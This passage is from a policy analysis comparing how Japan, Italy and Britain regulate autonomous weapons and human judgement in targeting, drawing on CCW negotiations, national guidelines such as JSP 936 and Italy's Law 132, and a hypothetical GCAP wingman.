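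The AI now clearly affects a destructive function. A-1 also becomes harder to satisfy, because once the link is lost, nobody can notice the hospital or call off the attack. The concept itself has to prevent disproportionate attacks, perhaps by forbidding the wingman to fire near any protected site that planners have marked. Reviewers would have to decide whether a map of those sites drawn up the day before is an adequate precaution.

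Under A-2, the project still has the stronger case on the question about weapons that operate completely without human involvement, because a commander chose the coast, the radar model and the time limit. The outcome depends on whether those choices amount to an appropriate level of human judgement. A sympathetic reviewer could say that the limits are tight enough for the commander to foresee what the wingman will attack. A stricter one could reply that judgement cannot "intervene" in an attack if the person exercising it has lost contact with the aircraft. The Japanese verb, *kaizai suru*, means roughly "to be interposed", which suggests a person standing between the software and the attack but does not specify when that person must act.

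If the aircraft passed, B-1 would require the project office to state in writing that the software has authority to engage targets for part of the mission. Reviewers would have to judge whether ten seconds is long enough for a real veto, and whether human involvement that ends before the attack is properly timed. The risk of relying too much on the software would also shift from the pilot, who may no longer see the targets, to the commander who decides to launch. Under B-6, reviewers could require the missiles to become safe whenever the link drops, which would remove much of the reason for letting the software fire.

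### Weapons and changes that the guideline does not cover

The ministry counts only machine learning as AI. So if the project office replaced the wingman's learned software with a hand-written library of radar pulses and a fixed rule to fire at any match inside the marked area, the wingman would need neither review, even though it would attack with no more human involvement than before.

In the 2024 strategy, the ministry explained that machine-learning systems bring problems that older rule-based programs did not, such as bias from training data. This is a good reason to exempt rule-based software from most of Requirement B, but not from A-2, because the amount of human judgement in an attack does not depend on how engineers wrote the software. Japan's promise still covers weapons that use rule-based software, although this procedure does not enforce it for them.

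The guideline also covers only research and development, and it does not apply to weapons that Japan buys ready-made. The ministry recommends that military units try out prototypes and take over managing the risk once testing has reduced it to an acceptable level. A later software update could turn the wingman that proposes targets into the one that fires, but the guideline would not require anyone to ask about A-2 again unless the ministry treated the update as a new development project.

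The ministry describes A-2 as a reflection of Japan's current policy stance and will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should adopt. Reviewers are supposed to keep checking Requirement A until development ends, so a long project might begin under one version of A-2 and finish under a stricter or looser one.

The ministry calls the guideline a living document, but Version 1 still appears to be the current text. The ministry also does not seem to have published the outcome of any review, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly reviewers interpret "appropriate". One reason to update the guideline is that it takes its definition of AI from the 2024 strategy, and the Thai news site RYT9 reports that the Vision of November 2026 revises that strategy.

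### Whether the guideline applies to GCAP

For projects that had already begun when the guideline came out, the ministry promises only to consider "individual responses", based on the guideline's intent and the progress of the work. The three governments launched GCAP two and a half years earlier, so the fighter seems to fall under this clause. The ministry could put it through both reviews, apply only the technical one or use a less formal process. It does not appear to have announced which it will do.

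There is a case for treating the shared fighter leniently, because the legal and policy review is meant to happen before a project starts and Japan could not cancel a joint aircraft as easily as one of its own. But the partners placed the main development contract only in July 2026, which suggests that much of the software that will handle weapons was still unwritten when the guideline appeared. The ministry might also treat later parts of the programme as new projects. A Japanese uncrewed wingman would be an obvious candidate, although some of the groundwork is older. The ministry's examples of AI research include a project on AI for uncrewed aircraft that began in the 2022 financial year.

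The closest thing to an official answer is a call for proposals on these wingmen. In August 2026 the ministry's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency invited companies to propose AI for uncrewed aircraft that will fly with Japan's next fighter, the GCAP aircraft. It gave a reference cost of about 600 million yen and wants results by March 2029 to use in designing the wingmen. The agency cites the guideline and starts from the premise that humans will exercise an appropriate level of judgement. It also gives extra marks to methods that go beyond hand-written rules, so the resulting software would probably count as AI under the guideline.

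The agency then concedes that human involvement cannot always be "ensured" (*kakuho*) in combat, because people may take an unpredictable amount of time to decide and their decision may reach the aircraft late or not at all. This is awkward for the ministry, which uses the same Japanese word in A-2 to describe the kind of weapon it will not develop.

To deal with the problem, the agency wants wingmen that can respond sensibly before the human decision arrives. Their software must be able to assess a fight involving several aircraft, medium-range missiles and electronic warfare, decide what to do, and explain its reasons in ordinary language when the pilot asks. The agency leaves open whether the software may decide to fire. A wingman that dodges a missile or moves to a better position while it waits for orders is no problem under A-2, but one that also fires while it waits is much like the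 hypothetical aircraft that continues its attack after losing the link.

### Officials who review their own ministry

The Japan Times reported that objectivity and reliability remained a key challenge for the guideline, because ministry officials are responsible for the screening. The reviewers and the project office work for the same minister, who wants to move quickly. In March 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense, the defence minister called for the SDF to become the world's best user of uncrewed equipment and to give up the perfectionism of demanding full performance from the start. This is sensible advice for a supply drone, but it might be used against an official who delayed an armed wingman because its pilots trusted the software too much.

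The ministry does not seem to have answered the criticism directly. Its best defence is that the guideline provides for outside experts, though they give opinions only in the technical review, and only when the ministry thinks it necessary. The guideline does not provide for them in the legal and policy review, which can stop a project. The ministry may also be short of qualified reviewers. It accepted in the 2024 strategy that its own personnel could not realistically do all its AI work, and Hinata-Yamaguchi finds that its offices for military AI are still small.

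The Japan Times also pointed out that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much companies disclose about AI data they regard as intellectual property. B-4 partly addresses this concern by calling for clear records of a system's methods, data and algorithms, a way to verify them later, and a named person accountable for them within the development organisation, which includes the companies. B-4 does not mention third parties, although the ministry's 2024 strategy quoted civilian guidance that developers should, as far as possible, keep records that third parties can check.

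The guideline also gives reviewers no power to demand a company's data. If the supplier of the wingman's software kept its training data secret, reviewers could test the finished software but would struggle to find out which radars were missing from that data. They could still advise against approving the design until the supplier disclosed the data, and a supplier that wanted the production contract might well do so.

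## Italy's case for banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

Italy first asks whether an autonomous weapon can comply with international humanitarian law, whereas Japan asks whether people are involved in its attacks. Italy wants to ban weapons that cannot comply and set rules for the people who design, command and use those that can. Italian diplomats have argued for this in Geneva since at least 2023 and added a good deal of detail during the drafting sessions of 2025 and 2026. Italy's AI law, passed in September 2025, does not cover what the armed forces do for national defence.

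### Two tiers and the line between them

Eugenio Poti, Italy's deputy representative to the Conference on Disarmament, presented Italy's position to the CCW's parties on 15 November 2023. In *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Poti (2023) called it a "two-tier, ban-or-regulate approach". He thought states could regulate autonomous weapons before industry had fully developed the technology.

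Italy's *National report regarding UNGA Resolution 79/239*, a 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, describes the two tiers more fully. Italy would ban lethal autonomous weapons that states cannot develop and use in accordance with international humanitarian law. It would regulate systems with "decision-making autonomy in critical functions" that can fully comply with that law. Italy would like states to adopt both tiers as a binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

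Italy describes weapons in the first tier as "ipso facto prohibited", meaning that their inability to comply is enough to ban them. Italy thus more or less concedes that the ban adds little to existing law, since no state may lawfully attack with a weapon that cannot distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The ban would matter more if it also stopped states from developing such weapons. Otherwise, the second tier contains most of the practical content of Italy's approach.

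Some delegations want to ban far more autonomous weapons than Italy does. On 31 August 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Holy See asked for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings or are likely to kill civilians incidentally. Sri Lanka wanted an unconditional ban on those designed to target people. Italy's test is more permissive because IHL allows attacks on enemy soldiers and some incidental civilian deaths, if they are not excessive. A weapon that targeted soldiers or incidentally killed civilians could therefore still belong in the regulated tier.

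It is less clear whether Italy would ban or regulate a weapon that seems lawful but that nobody supervises. Suppose that a GCAP wingman could tell military radars from civilian ones more reliably than any pilot, and attacked the military ones without consulting anyone. If compliance with IHL depended only on accuracy, Italy would regulate this wingman and not ban it. But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft Italy was discussing in early 2026, treats context-appropriate human judgement and control as necessary for compliance. *Section III* (2026), a March statement by the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, calls that clause "of utmost importance". If the law requires human judgement, an air force could not lawfully send the wingman out without it.

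This brings Italy close to Japan's ban through different reasoning. But the clause concerns how people use a weapon, so an air force could argue that the same wingman would be lawful under supervision and so is not a weapon that *cannot* comply. Italy would then forbid the unsupervised attack but allow the aircraft.

### Why Italy wants people involved from design to use

In its 2025 report, Italy calls the human element crucial throughout a weapon's life, including its design, development, production, deployment and use. It wants states to retain an appropriate level of human judgement and control, partly so that somebody remains responsible and accountable under international humanitarian law.

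The practical case for starting so early is that designers' choices limit what everyone after them can do. If they leave a radio receiver off a missile to save weight, the pilot cannot abort the attack after release. If they train the recognition software without examples of civilian harbour radars, the software may present one to the pilot as a high-confidence target. A pilot who first uses the system in combat can do little about either problem. Investigators also need to be able to trace a failure to the person who made the original design choice.

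If human control is spread over a weapon's whole life cycle, there may be very little of it at the moment of attack. A government could argue that an engineer exercised human judgement in 2031 by choosing the confidence level at which a wingman would fire in 2040. Italy's report offers some protection against this argument because its conclusion supports human control "in the decision-making phase to use weapons". That seems to put a person at the authorisation step, but the decision to use a weapon could mean either approving each target or launching a wingman that will choose its own.

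Italy developed the idea in a joint working paper on the "human element", which it submitted to the GGE in 2025 with Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament reports in *Italy's participation in the second 2025 session* (2025) that the paper accompanied Italy's argument in Geneva for appropriate human control over the entire life cycle. Sweden, a co-sponsor, told the Group in September 2026 that the human control needed depends on what IHL requires in the operational context, and that people can exercise it directly or indirectly, including through technical systems. Sweden added that it had already compromised by accepting "context-appropriate human judgement and control", after years in which many states had supported "meaningful human control".

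In the same year, Italy's GCAP partners, Japan and Britain, submitted a different paper, a set of draft articles, with the United States and eight other countries. No state sponsored both papers, according to the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Germany, which hopes to join the fighter programme, sponsored the same paper as Italy.

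Italy has since accepted a looser description of control than it wanted. For the Group's last session, the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The new order makes clear that "human" applies only to judgement, whereas before it could also apply to control, so a technical limit inside the weapon might now count as control. To balance the change, the chair included a second sentence allowing people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they had determined that using the weapon would comply with IHL.

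On 1 September 2026, Italy said it would have preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new order together with the second sentence, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Portugal was more worried and warned that readers might take the phrase to allow control without a human in the loop. Ireland objected that a judgement made once, before activation, means less the longer a system operates. It wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation.

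The difference would matter if a wingman lost radio contact. Under the package Italy accepted, a commander could judge before launch that attacks on one model of radar along a marked coast would be lawful, and the wingman's mission file could then provide indirect control by keeping it within those limits. Under Ireland's wording, the commander would also need a way to act on a change of mind. That requirement is modest if the link fails for five minutes, but after six hours the commander's original judgement may no longer match what is on the coast.

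### A weapon that identifies, selects and engages

Italy defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. All three functions must be autonomous. Italy prefers to define these weapons by function rather than physical characteristics, which makes sense for a formation whose sensors, computers and missiles may be on different aircraft.

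In September 2025, the Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament wrote in *Section I* (2025) that Italy's definition implied the use of AI in all three phases. Six months later, the mission's *Section I* (2026) repeated the definition but replaced "artificial intelligence" with "autonomy". The change is an improvement, though the mission gave no reason for it. A wingman that compared radar pulses with a hand-written library and fired at every match might have fallen outside the first version, depending on what counts as AI, but the second version covers it. Japan's review procedure could still miss such a wingman for the same reason.

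The definition excludes many weapons that use a lot of software. If a pilot picks a radar and fires a missile that steers itself, the missile is outside the definition because a person selected the target. A wingman that finds forty contacts, ranks five of them and cannot fire until the pilot approves one is also outside it. Even if the software mistakes a hospital's communications mast for a military radar and the pilot approves the target within two seconds, the weapon still does not perform all three functions by itself.

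Italy also supports excluding weapons from the proposed instrument when people have determined the specific target or group of targets. It endorsed a clause to this effect on 31 August 2026, arguing that the instrument should deal with cases in which human operators do not define the object of the attack. France interpreted the clause in a similar way at the same session. Existing international law would still apply to the excluded weapons, so using them to attack civilians would remain illegal, but their users would not be subject to the instrument's additional measures on judgement and control.

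How much the clause excludes depends on what makes a group "specific". On 1 September, Norway, which had co-sponsored the paper on the human element, said it understood the clause to cover a single enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, or a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. It did not think the clause covered three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator had named each of them.

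On Norway's reading, three radars on one headland would count as a specific group, but a wingman sent to destroy two radars on separate headlands might fall within the definition, even though the pilot had picked both. This result is slightly odd if the definition is meant to identify weapons whose targets nobody has chosen. It makes more sense if the concern is how much the wingman has to work out on its own between attacks.

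More seriously, Brazil objected that a person may choose a target without knowing the circumstances in which the weapon will attack it. For instance, a planner might select a radar at midnight and send a wingman that arrives at noon, after ambulances have parked beside the radar. The planner could not have weighed the danger to the people in the ambulances. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Israel replied that what mattered was who determined the target, and Singapore pointed out that no operator can fully determine the circumstances of an attack.

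Italy had endorsed a version of the clause without Brazil's condition. This fits its view that the instrument should cover only weapons that are autonomous in all three functions. But under that version, a weapon would not meet the definition just because a long time passed between a human decision and the attack. In the case of the wingman with the midnight target, protection would have to come from the ordinary duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which is hard to perform without a radio link.

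### Automatic defences against missiles and drones

Guns that shoot down incoming missiles perform all three critical functions, so they seem to meet this part of the definition of an autonomous weapon. Italy wanted to exclude them, and in September 2025 it argued that a system must be suitable for causing death to count as a LAWS. Such a system would still count even if someone used it only to injure people or damage property.

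The draft at that time referred to using a weapon "to damage or destroy objects". Italy asked the Group to remove those words to settle any doubt about automatic defensive systems against missiles and drones. The words caused trouble because a gun that shoots down drones normally destroys objects and may never kill anyone, whereas a missile built to kill a tank's crew is still a lethal weapon when it hits an empty tank.

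The words were still in the Group's draft of December 2025. In March 2026 Italy accepted the passage as a balanced compromise and proposed that states negotiate the exclusion of specific weapon systems later. It repeated this proposal in August, so its position leaves open whether automatic defences would count as LAWS.

Italy's test could be hard to apply to a combat aircraft. In a hypothetical case, the GCAP fighter carries small interceptors that launch automatically at incoming missiles, because the pilot would have only a second or two to react. Hitting a missile kills nobody, but if the interceptor could also home in on a crewed aircraft, it would be suitable for causing death and might be a lethal autonomous weapon under that test. The designers could restrict the software to targets with the size and speed of a missile. Lawyers would then have to decide whether lethality depends on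 the interceptor alone or on the interceptor together with its software. If the software counts, an update could change whether the weapon is classed as lethal.

### Research, learning in flight and the number of attacks

Italy's main worry about research was a clause under which states would "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The clause let states keep, acquire or transfer small numbers of these weapons, but only for training and to develop countermeasures. In March 2026 Italy objected that the wording was unclear and could to some extent constrain technological research.

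Italy did not give an example, but prototypes are a likely one. The first wingman built might confuse military and civilian radars half the time, and engineers would run trials to find and correct this. If the clause applied to prototypes, engineers would have to know that the wingman complied with IHL before they built it. An exception for testing would probably address the concern, and Italy said it was ready to consider other wording.

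This is in some tension with Italy's own approach, which bans weapons that states cannot lawfully *develop* and calls for a human element from the design stage onwards. The two are compatible if Italy accepts supervised research on an unreliable weapon but would not let anyone put it into service. Japan's stated position is stricter, because its promise about development includes no exception for research.

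Italy was more supportive of a limit on weapons that change their own missions. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. Italy supported this because it would restrict what its delegation called "strong AI systems", meaning systems that learn after activation and automatically alter the parameters people have set. In September 2026 it added that such systems raise the risk of unintended engagements.

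A GCAP wingman could run into this limit even when working normally. Suppose it is ordered to attack one model of radar along 50 kilometres of coast for twenty minutes, and it finds none. It could change course to search the area more thoroughly, because that would not change its parameters. It would need a person's agreement to search the next bay or to treat a similar radar as a target. If the communications link were down, it would have to continue within its original orders or return to base. The draft does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant, so engineers would need to agree on a figure for each parameter.

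Türkiye argued that systems facing jamming or a cyberattack must retain enough autonomy to defend themselves and complete their mission. It also suggested that people might authorise the later use of a modified system instead of approving every modification in advance. Italy did not ask for this flexibility, and it wanted to keep a measure requiring a way to deactivate weapons, automatically or by hand.

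Italy took the more permissive side on whether to limit the number of attacks. Earlier drafts said states should limit the number of engagements a weapon could carry out autonomously, along with types of target, duration and geographical scope. The chair proposed deleting the limit on engagements, and Italy agreed. It considered the number an ineffective form of control that might in practice lead to a proliferation of systems. Presumably, an air force that could allow each wingman only two autonomous attacks would send more wingmen, for example five instead of two.

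Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, saw no reason for a state that wished to obey the law to reject such a limit. Ireland considered it one of the few concrete restraints in the text on how long a weapon can act on an old human judgement. A cap does limit the damage from a single mistake. If faulty software mistakes every civilian harbour radar for a military one, a wingman with permission for two attacks will do less harm than one that keeps firing until it runs out of missiles. Italy's objection shows that a cap on each aircraft is easy to evade, but a cap on the whole formation would be harder to evade. Türkiye opposed even that, since it thought nobody could sensibly fix a number in advance for operations with several platforms, which are the kind GCAP's designers are planning.

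Italy also saw no need for a separate measure confining autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, because it thought the text already contained the idea. By September 2026 the draft no longer included that measure, though it still restricted geographical scope. Stop Killer Robots regretted the omission.

In March 2026 Italy also proposed that trials should reflect "actual battlefield conditions", a more demanding standard than the draft's "realistic simulations". For a wingman this would presumably mean jamming, decoys and unfamiliar radars. But Italy also wanted people to understand a weapon's limitations "adequately", to avoid constraining commanders unduly. The Permanent Mission's *Section IV* (2026) contains both proposals. It also suggests directing guidance and training at everyone in the responsible chain of command, instead of mentioning the "human operator"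 separately. This would rightly include the officer who approves a mission file, but give the pilot less prominence.

### What Italian law requires of military AI

Italy's statements in Geneva are proposals for an international instrument and do not bind Italian companies. Italy has also endorsed several political declarations, none of which is a treaty. They include the US-led declaration that Japan joined and the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. In February 2025 Italy endorsed another, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled weapon systems, whose supporters affirm that responsibility and accountability can never pass to machines.

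Italy's parliament adopted Law 132 on AI in September 2025, published in the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Article 3 requires those who develop and apply AI for general purposes to respect human autonomy and decision-making power, and to ensure human oversight and intervention. If this rule applied to a GCAP wingman, it would give Italy's position on human control a basis in domestic law.

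Article 6 of Law 132, however, excludes activities that the armed forces carry out for national defence. These activities must still respect the fundamental rights and freedoms in the constitution, and must not undermine democratic institutions and debate. The article does not list the rule on human oversight among those that continue to apply. Article 7 leaves treatment decisions to medical professionals, whatever the software recommends, but the law does not give pilots equivalent authority over the decision to fire.

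A second paragraph of Article 6 requires AI development to follow the law's conditions on data and processes, which must be accurate, reliable, secure and transparent in proportion to the sector. Because this paragraph is in the article on security and defence, it may well apply to military software, although the first paragraph seems to suggest otherwise. Even if it does apply, it would serve the same purpose as Japan's technical checks on bias and reliability and would not require anyone to assess how much human judgement an attack involves.

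The exclusion mentions the armed forces but not their suppliers, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers Leonardo, the Italian company helping to design the GCAP aircraft. But Law 132 must be interpreted in line with the European Union's AI Act, which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, whoever develops them. Leonardo's engineers would therefore probably be exempt when writing software only for the fighter, but might not be if they adapted the same software for civilian aircraft.

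Article 6 does not provide for a review like the one under Japan's Requirement A-2, in which reviewers ask about human judgement and can stop a project that fails. Italy would have to establish an equivalent by other means, such as the defence ministry's internal rules or contract requirements. The ministry could put the two-tier approach into a specification for a wingman without a new law, and the engineers would then have to comply.

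Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges Italy, as a party, to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In March 2026 Italy also supported reviewing modifications that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. An update that gave a wingman permission to fire would certainly call for such a review, though Japan's guideline might not cover it.

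An Article 36 review covers only legality, so an Italian reviewer could not reject the updated wingman because the government disliked giving machines so much freedom. The reviewer would have to find that nobody could use it lawfully, or that its lawful uses were too narrow to justify the update. If Italy is right that compliance with IHL depends on human judgement and control, the reviewer has good reason to ask who would exercise them once the wingman lost its link. But the wingman could pass without a pilot approving any of its shots if the reviewer accepts that a commander's limits on area, time and type of target are enough.

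## Britain's rule of context-appropriate human involvement

Britain, like Japan, judges autonomous weapons by how people are involved in using them, but it sets no fixed minimum for that involvement. It might require a person to approve every shot from one weapon and let a person just set limits in advance for another. Officials decide how much involvement is enough for each weapon and each situation.

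### What the rule forbids

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out the rule in its policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. In an annex, it adds that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

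Two years later Britain explained what it meant by "fully autonomous" weapons. The UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* defines them as weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement, or for whose actions no person is responsible and accountable. In the same document, Britain argues that no state should develop or deploy them.

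The promise is rather circular because Britain undertakes not to build weapons that break its own rule. The promise's scope therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "appropriate". But Britain also told the UN that human involvement must produce "meaningful human control", enough to satisfy British policy, ethical principles and IHL. Japan dropped the phrase "meaningful human control" in the same year. A token human role, such as switching a weapon on, should therefore fail the British test, but it might satisfy the narrowest reading of Japan's promise.

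### Control through design, limits and supervision

Britain describes human involvement as qualified and authorised people using their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what an autonomous system does. It expects them to do this at many points in a weapon's life.

Some of the control comes from design. The government wants its specification for developers to ensure that users can rely on a weapon's autonomous functions and still answer for the results. Developers must analyse how to divide tasks between people and the machine, then test the weapon in the field. Italy's similar life-cycle approach has a weakness, which is that an engineer's early decision might count as control over a later attack. Britain partly avoids this by insisting that accountability for a weapon in use stays with its operators and commanders and does not shift to developers.

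People can also exercise control by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operational parameters, such as the area it may search. The Ministry of Defence presents these as alternatives, so limits set before launch can be enough on their own. It warns that requiring real-time supervision in every case could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" on operations.

The appropriate form of human involvement depends on the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats, the time available and the risk that the system will act in unintended ways. A wingman hunting one model of radar over open sea might need only limits on where and how long it operates, while the same aircraft over a busy port might need a pilot to approve each target. Britain does not say how to weigh these factors, or how loose the limits can be before a person has to supervise.

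### How the ministry applies the rule

In November 2024 the ministry turned the policy into instructions for its staff with a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936. Staff must follow it from the moment they identify a possible use for AI until the equipment leaves service. The directive covers other kinds of AI besides machine learning, including expert systems, which apply knowledge that people have written down as rules.

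A project team begins by taking legal advice and assessing the ethical risks, and repeats the assessment whenever a change to the project alters those risks. It combines the likelihood and impact of each risk into a rating, which determines who must approve the project:

- The military command or other organisation running the project oversees minor and moderate risks.
- A body with authority across the whole ministry, such as its investment committee, oversees major risks.
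- The most serious risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

The ministry gives special attention to AI in weapons, but a weapon's team has to refer it to the ministry's central AI policy unit only when the risk is high enough to warrant ownership at that level.

The rating has a weakness, because it measures the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. For example, if a wingman relied on satellite navigation to stay inside its permitted area, the team could treat that boundary as a safeguard and give the project a lower rating. A less senior official would then approve it. If jamming disabled the navigation, the wingman would pose a greater risk than that official had accepted.

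The directive sets stricter requirements for evidence. For every agreed use of a system, the team must explain in writing where human involvement occurs and who is accountable. It must also analyse how people and AI divide the work in each mode and at each level of autonomy, and show that people remain in control of the effects. If an uncrewed wingman relied on a pilot to approve targets while the radio link worked but fired by itself when the link failed, the team could not use the pilot's role in the first mode to justify the second.

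The team must also define the conditions in which the AI will operate and constrain its behaviour, for example by area, time or function. It must set performance targets and demonstrate that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that reflects the danger of failure. The team must verify a machine-learning system using data kept separate from its training data. Lawyers separately review any new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

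Each large organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee these checks. All had done so by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Every year, the organisations' boards must send the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. If a system in service behaves unacceptably, its users must withdraw it until the right authority has reviewed it. The senior officers must also satisfy themselves that any foreign AI Britain uses meets British policy. This requirement would presumably cover AI software that Japanese or Italian engineers write for GCAP.

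Japan reviews every weapon project covered by its procedure against the same policy questions before the project starts, and the Japanese ministry cancels any project that fails. Britain has no such standard questions and expects to be able to correct most designs, but it continues its checks after a weapon enters service and also applies them to AI it buys ready-made.

It is harder to judge how strictly Britain applies its checks in practice. The Ministry of Defence called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk.

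### Why Britain leaves the level of control open

The best argument for flexibility is that no single level of control suits every weapon. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or at least 1.7 kilometres per second. A crew that detected one 25 kilometres away would have less than 15 seconds to recognise it, decide and fire. Requiring a person to approve each shot could get the crew killed without protecting any civilians. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, reported that automatic air defences had already been in use for more than 20 years and cited an estimate that 89 countries operated them.

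A fixed rule can also be too weak. If Britain required only human approval, a designer could comply by giving a pilot four seconds to press a button. A commander might exercise far more judgement by studying a stretch of empty sea for an hour and then allowing a wingman to attack one type of radar there for ten minutes. Britain's test at least allows officials to reject the four-second approval and accept the commander's advance authorisation.

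The ministry also argues that any limits it set itself early in development would be arbitrary and soon out of date. This is less convincing, since a government can revise a limit when the technology changes. It can also set different limits for different kinds of weapon. A gun that only shoots down missiles could fire without a pilot's approval, while an aircraft that attacks targets on land could face stricter terms.

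### Whether an engineer could test it

The British non-profit Article 36, which works to reduce harm from weapons and shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews, assessed the policy in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*. It welcomed the government's recognition that there are limits to what machines should do, and its decision to drop an older definition of full autonomy that covered only futuristic machines able to understand a commander's broader intentions. But it objected that the new wording, "context-appropriate human involvement", "could mean almost anything" and left the military to decide what was appropriate.

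The campaigners wanted the policy to mention human control over where and for how long a weapon operates, and human understanding of what will make it attack. They also complained that the government had not said whether a machine could identify people and fire on them automatically. Article 36's managing director, Richard Moyes, sat on the ministry's advisory panel on AI ethics, but the panel took no part in writing the policy on autonomous weapons.

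Others have also asked for more detail. In September 2022, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would explain the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" to officers who needed operational guidance, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). In evidence published by the UK Parliament, an expert witness told a Lords committee that the idea might gain support abroad but suggested that working through its meaning would help.

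In JSP 936, the ministry replies that it cannot list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that designers can make a given concept acceptable.

This reply has some merit. Engineers can test whether a wingman's missiles become safe after twenty minutes or when it leaves a marked area, but no trial could show whether it had "context-appropriate human involvement". JSP 936 is supposed to turn that general phrase into specific requirements like the missile limits. It also supplies some of what the campaigners found missing in 2022, by requiring teams to constrain the system's behaviour and consider everyone it affects, including the targets of military action.

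But the trial would only show that the wingman stops after twenty minutes, not that twenty minutes was appropriate or that six hours would have been too long. The officials who approve the project have to decide that, and JSP 936 sets no maximum duration, no minimum time for a pilot to object and no rule on whether software may select people as targets. The objection therefore still holds against the rule itself, even if each project eventually produces requirements that engineers can test. The ministry does not seem to publish its approval decisions either, so outsiders cannot work out from past cases what it considers appropriate.

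### Ministers' statements in 2026

Ministers repeated the rule early in 2026. In a written answer in February, Luke Pollard told Parliament that AI in targeting did not reduce the need for robust human judgement (Ministry of Defence, 2026). In another on 23 April, he said the department "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement (Ministry of Defence, *Armed Forces*, 2026).

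Al Carns, the armed forces minister, sounded less restrictive in an interview after a drone industry summit in Riga on 27 May. Charles Clover reported the interview three days later in the Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Carns said that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

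In the same interview, Carns said these views were consistent with government policy and that Britain would stick to its strict rules on autonomous weapons. There appears to have been no other clarification, and no separate correction from the ministry.

Carns was probably right about the policy, which does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. Under the 2022 rule, a commander may instead rely on limits set beforehand if the context makes this appropriate. But the Financial Times also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Making it optional would contradict the rule, because Britain says it will not develop weapons with no human involvement at all. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that taking people out of targeting decisions could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility and the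 protection of civilians.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he was worried about frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, and particularly about systems that might build their successors without human direction. The announcement does not mention weapons, and neither does *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), an exchange published by the MP Liam Byrne in which the prime minister discussed AI companies and cyberattacks.

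Burnham's first principle is nonetheless stricter than the weapons rule, because it requires people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and to step in. Nobody could do that with an uncrewed wingman that had lost its radio link, even if its commander had set careful limits before launch. If the government applied the principle to weapons, it would have to abandon its view that limits set in advance can be enough, and there is no sign that it intends to.

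The written policy has not yet changed, but the ministry is preparing to revise it. Its ethics panel had an update to the responsible AI policy on the agenda in December 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). In February 2026 the government began reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the ministry then promised new frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use, but it has yet to publish either. The plan also allocates £300 million over four years to British uncrewed wingmen, and the ministry wants a demonstrator flying by 2030.

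## Binding treaty or agreed guidance: where the three governments part in Geneva

Britain and Japan set their limits on autonomous weapons in policies that ministers can rewrite, and neither policy binds anyone else. Italy wants a new protocol to the CCW that would legally bind every state that accepted it. Britain and Japan also want agreed rules, but have not insisted that they be legally binding. This is the first disagreement among the GCAP partners that does not depend on how an ambiguous phrase is read.

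Nearly all of the CCW's rules about particular weapons are in its protocols, and each state chooses which protocols to accept. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and binds only the states that have consented. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore bind Italy but not Britain or Japan. But the CCW's parties must first adopt it by consensus, and they last did so for a new protocol in 2003, when they adopted one on unexploded munitions.

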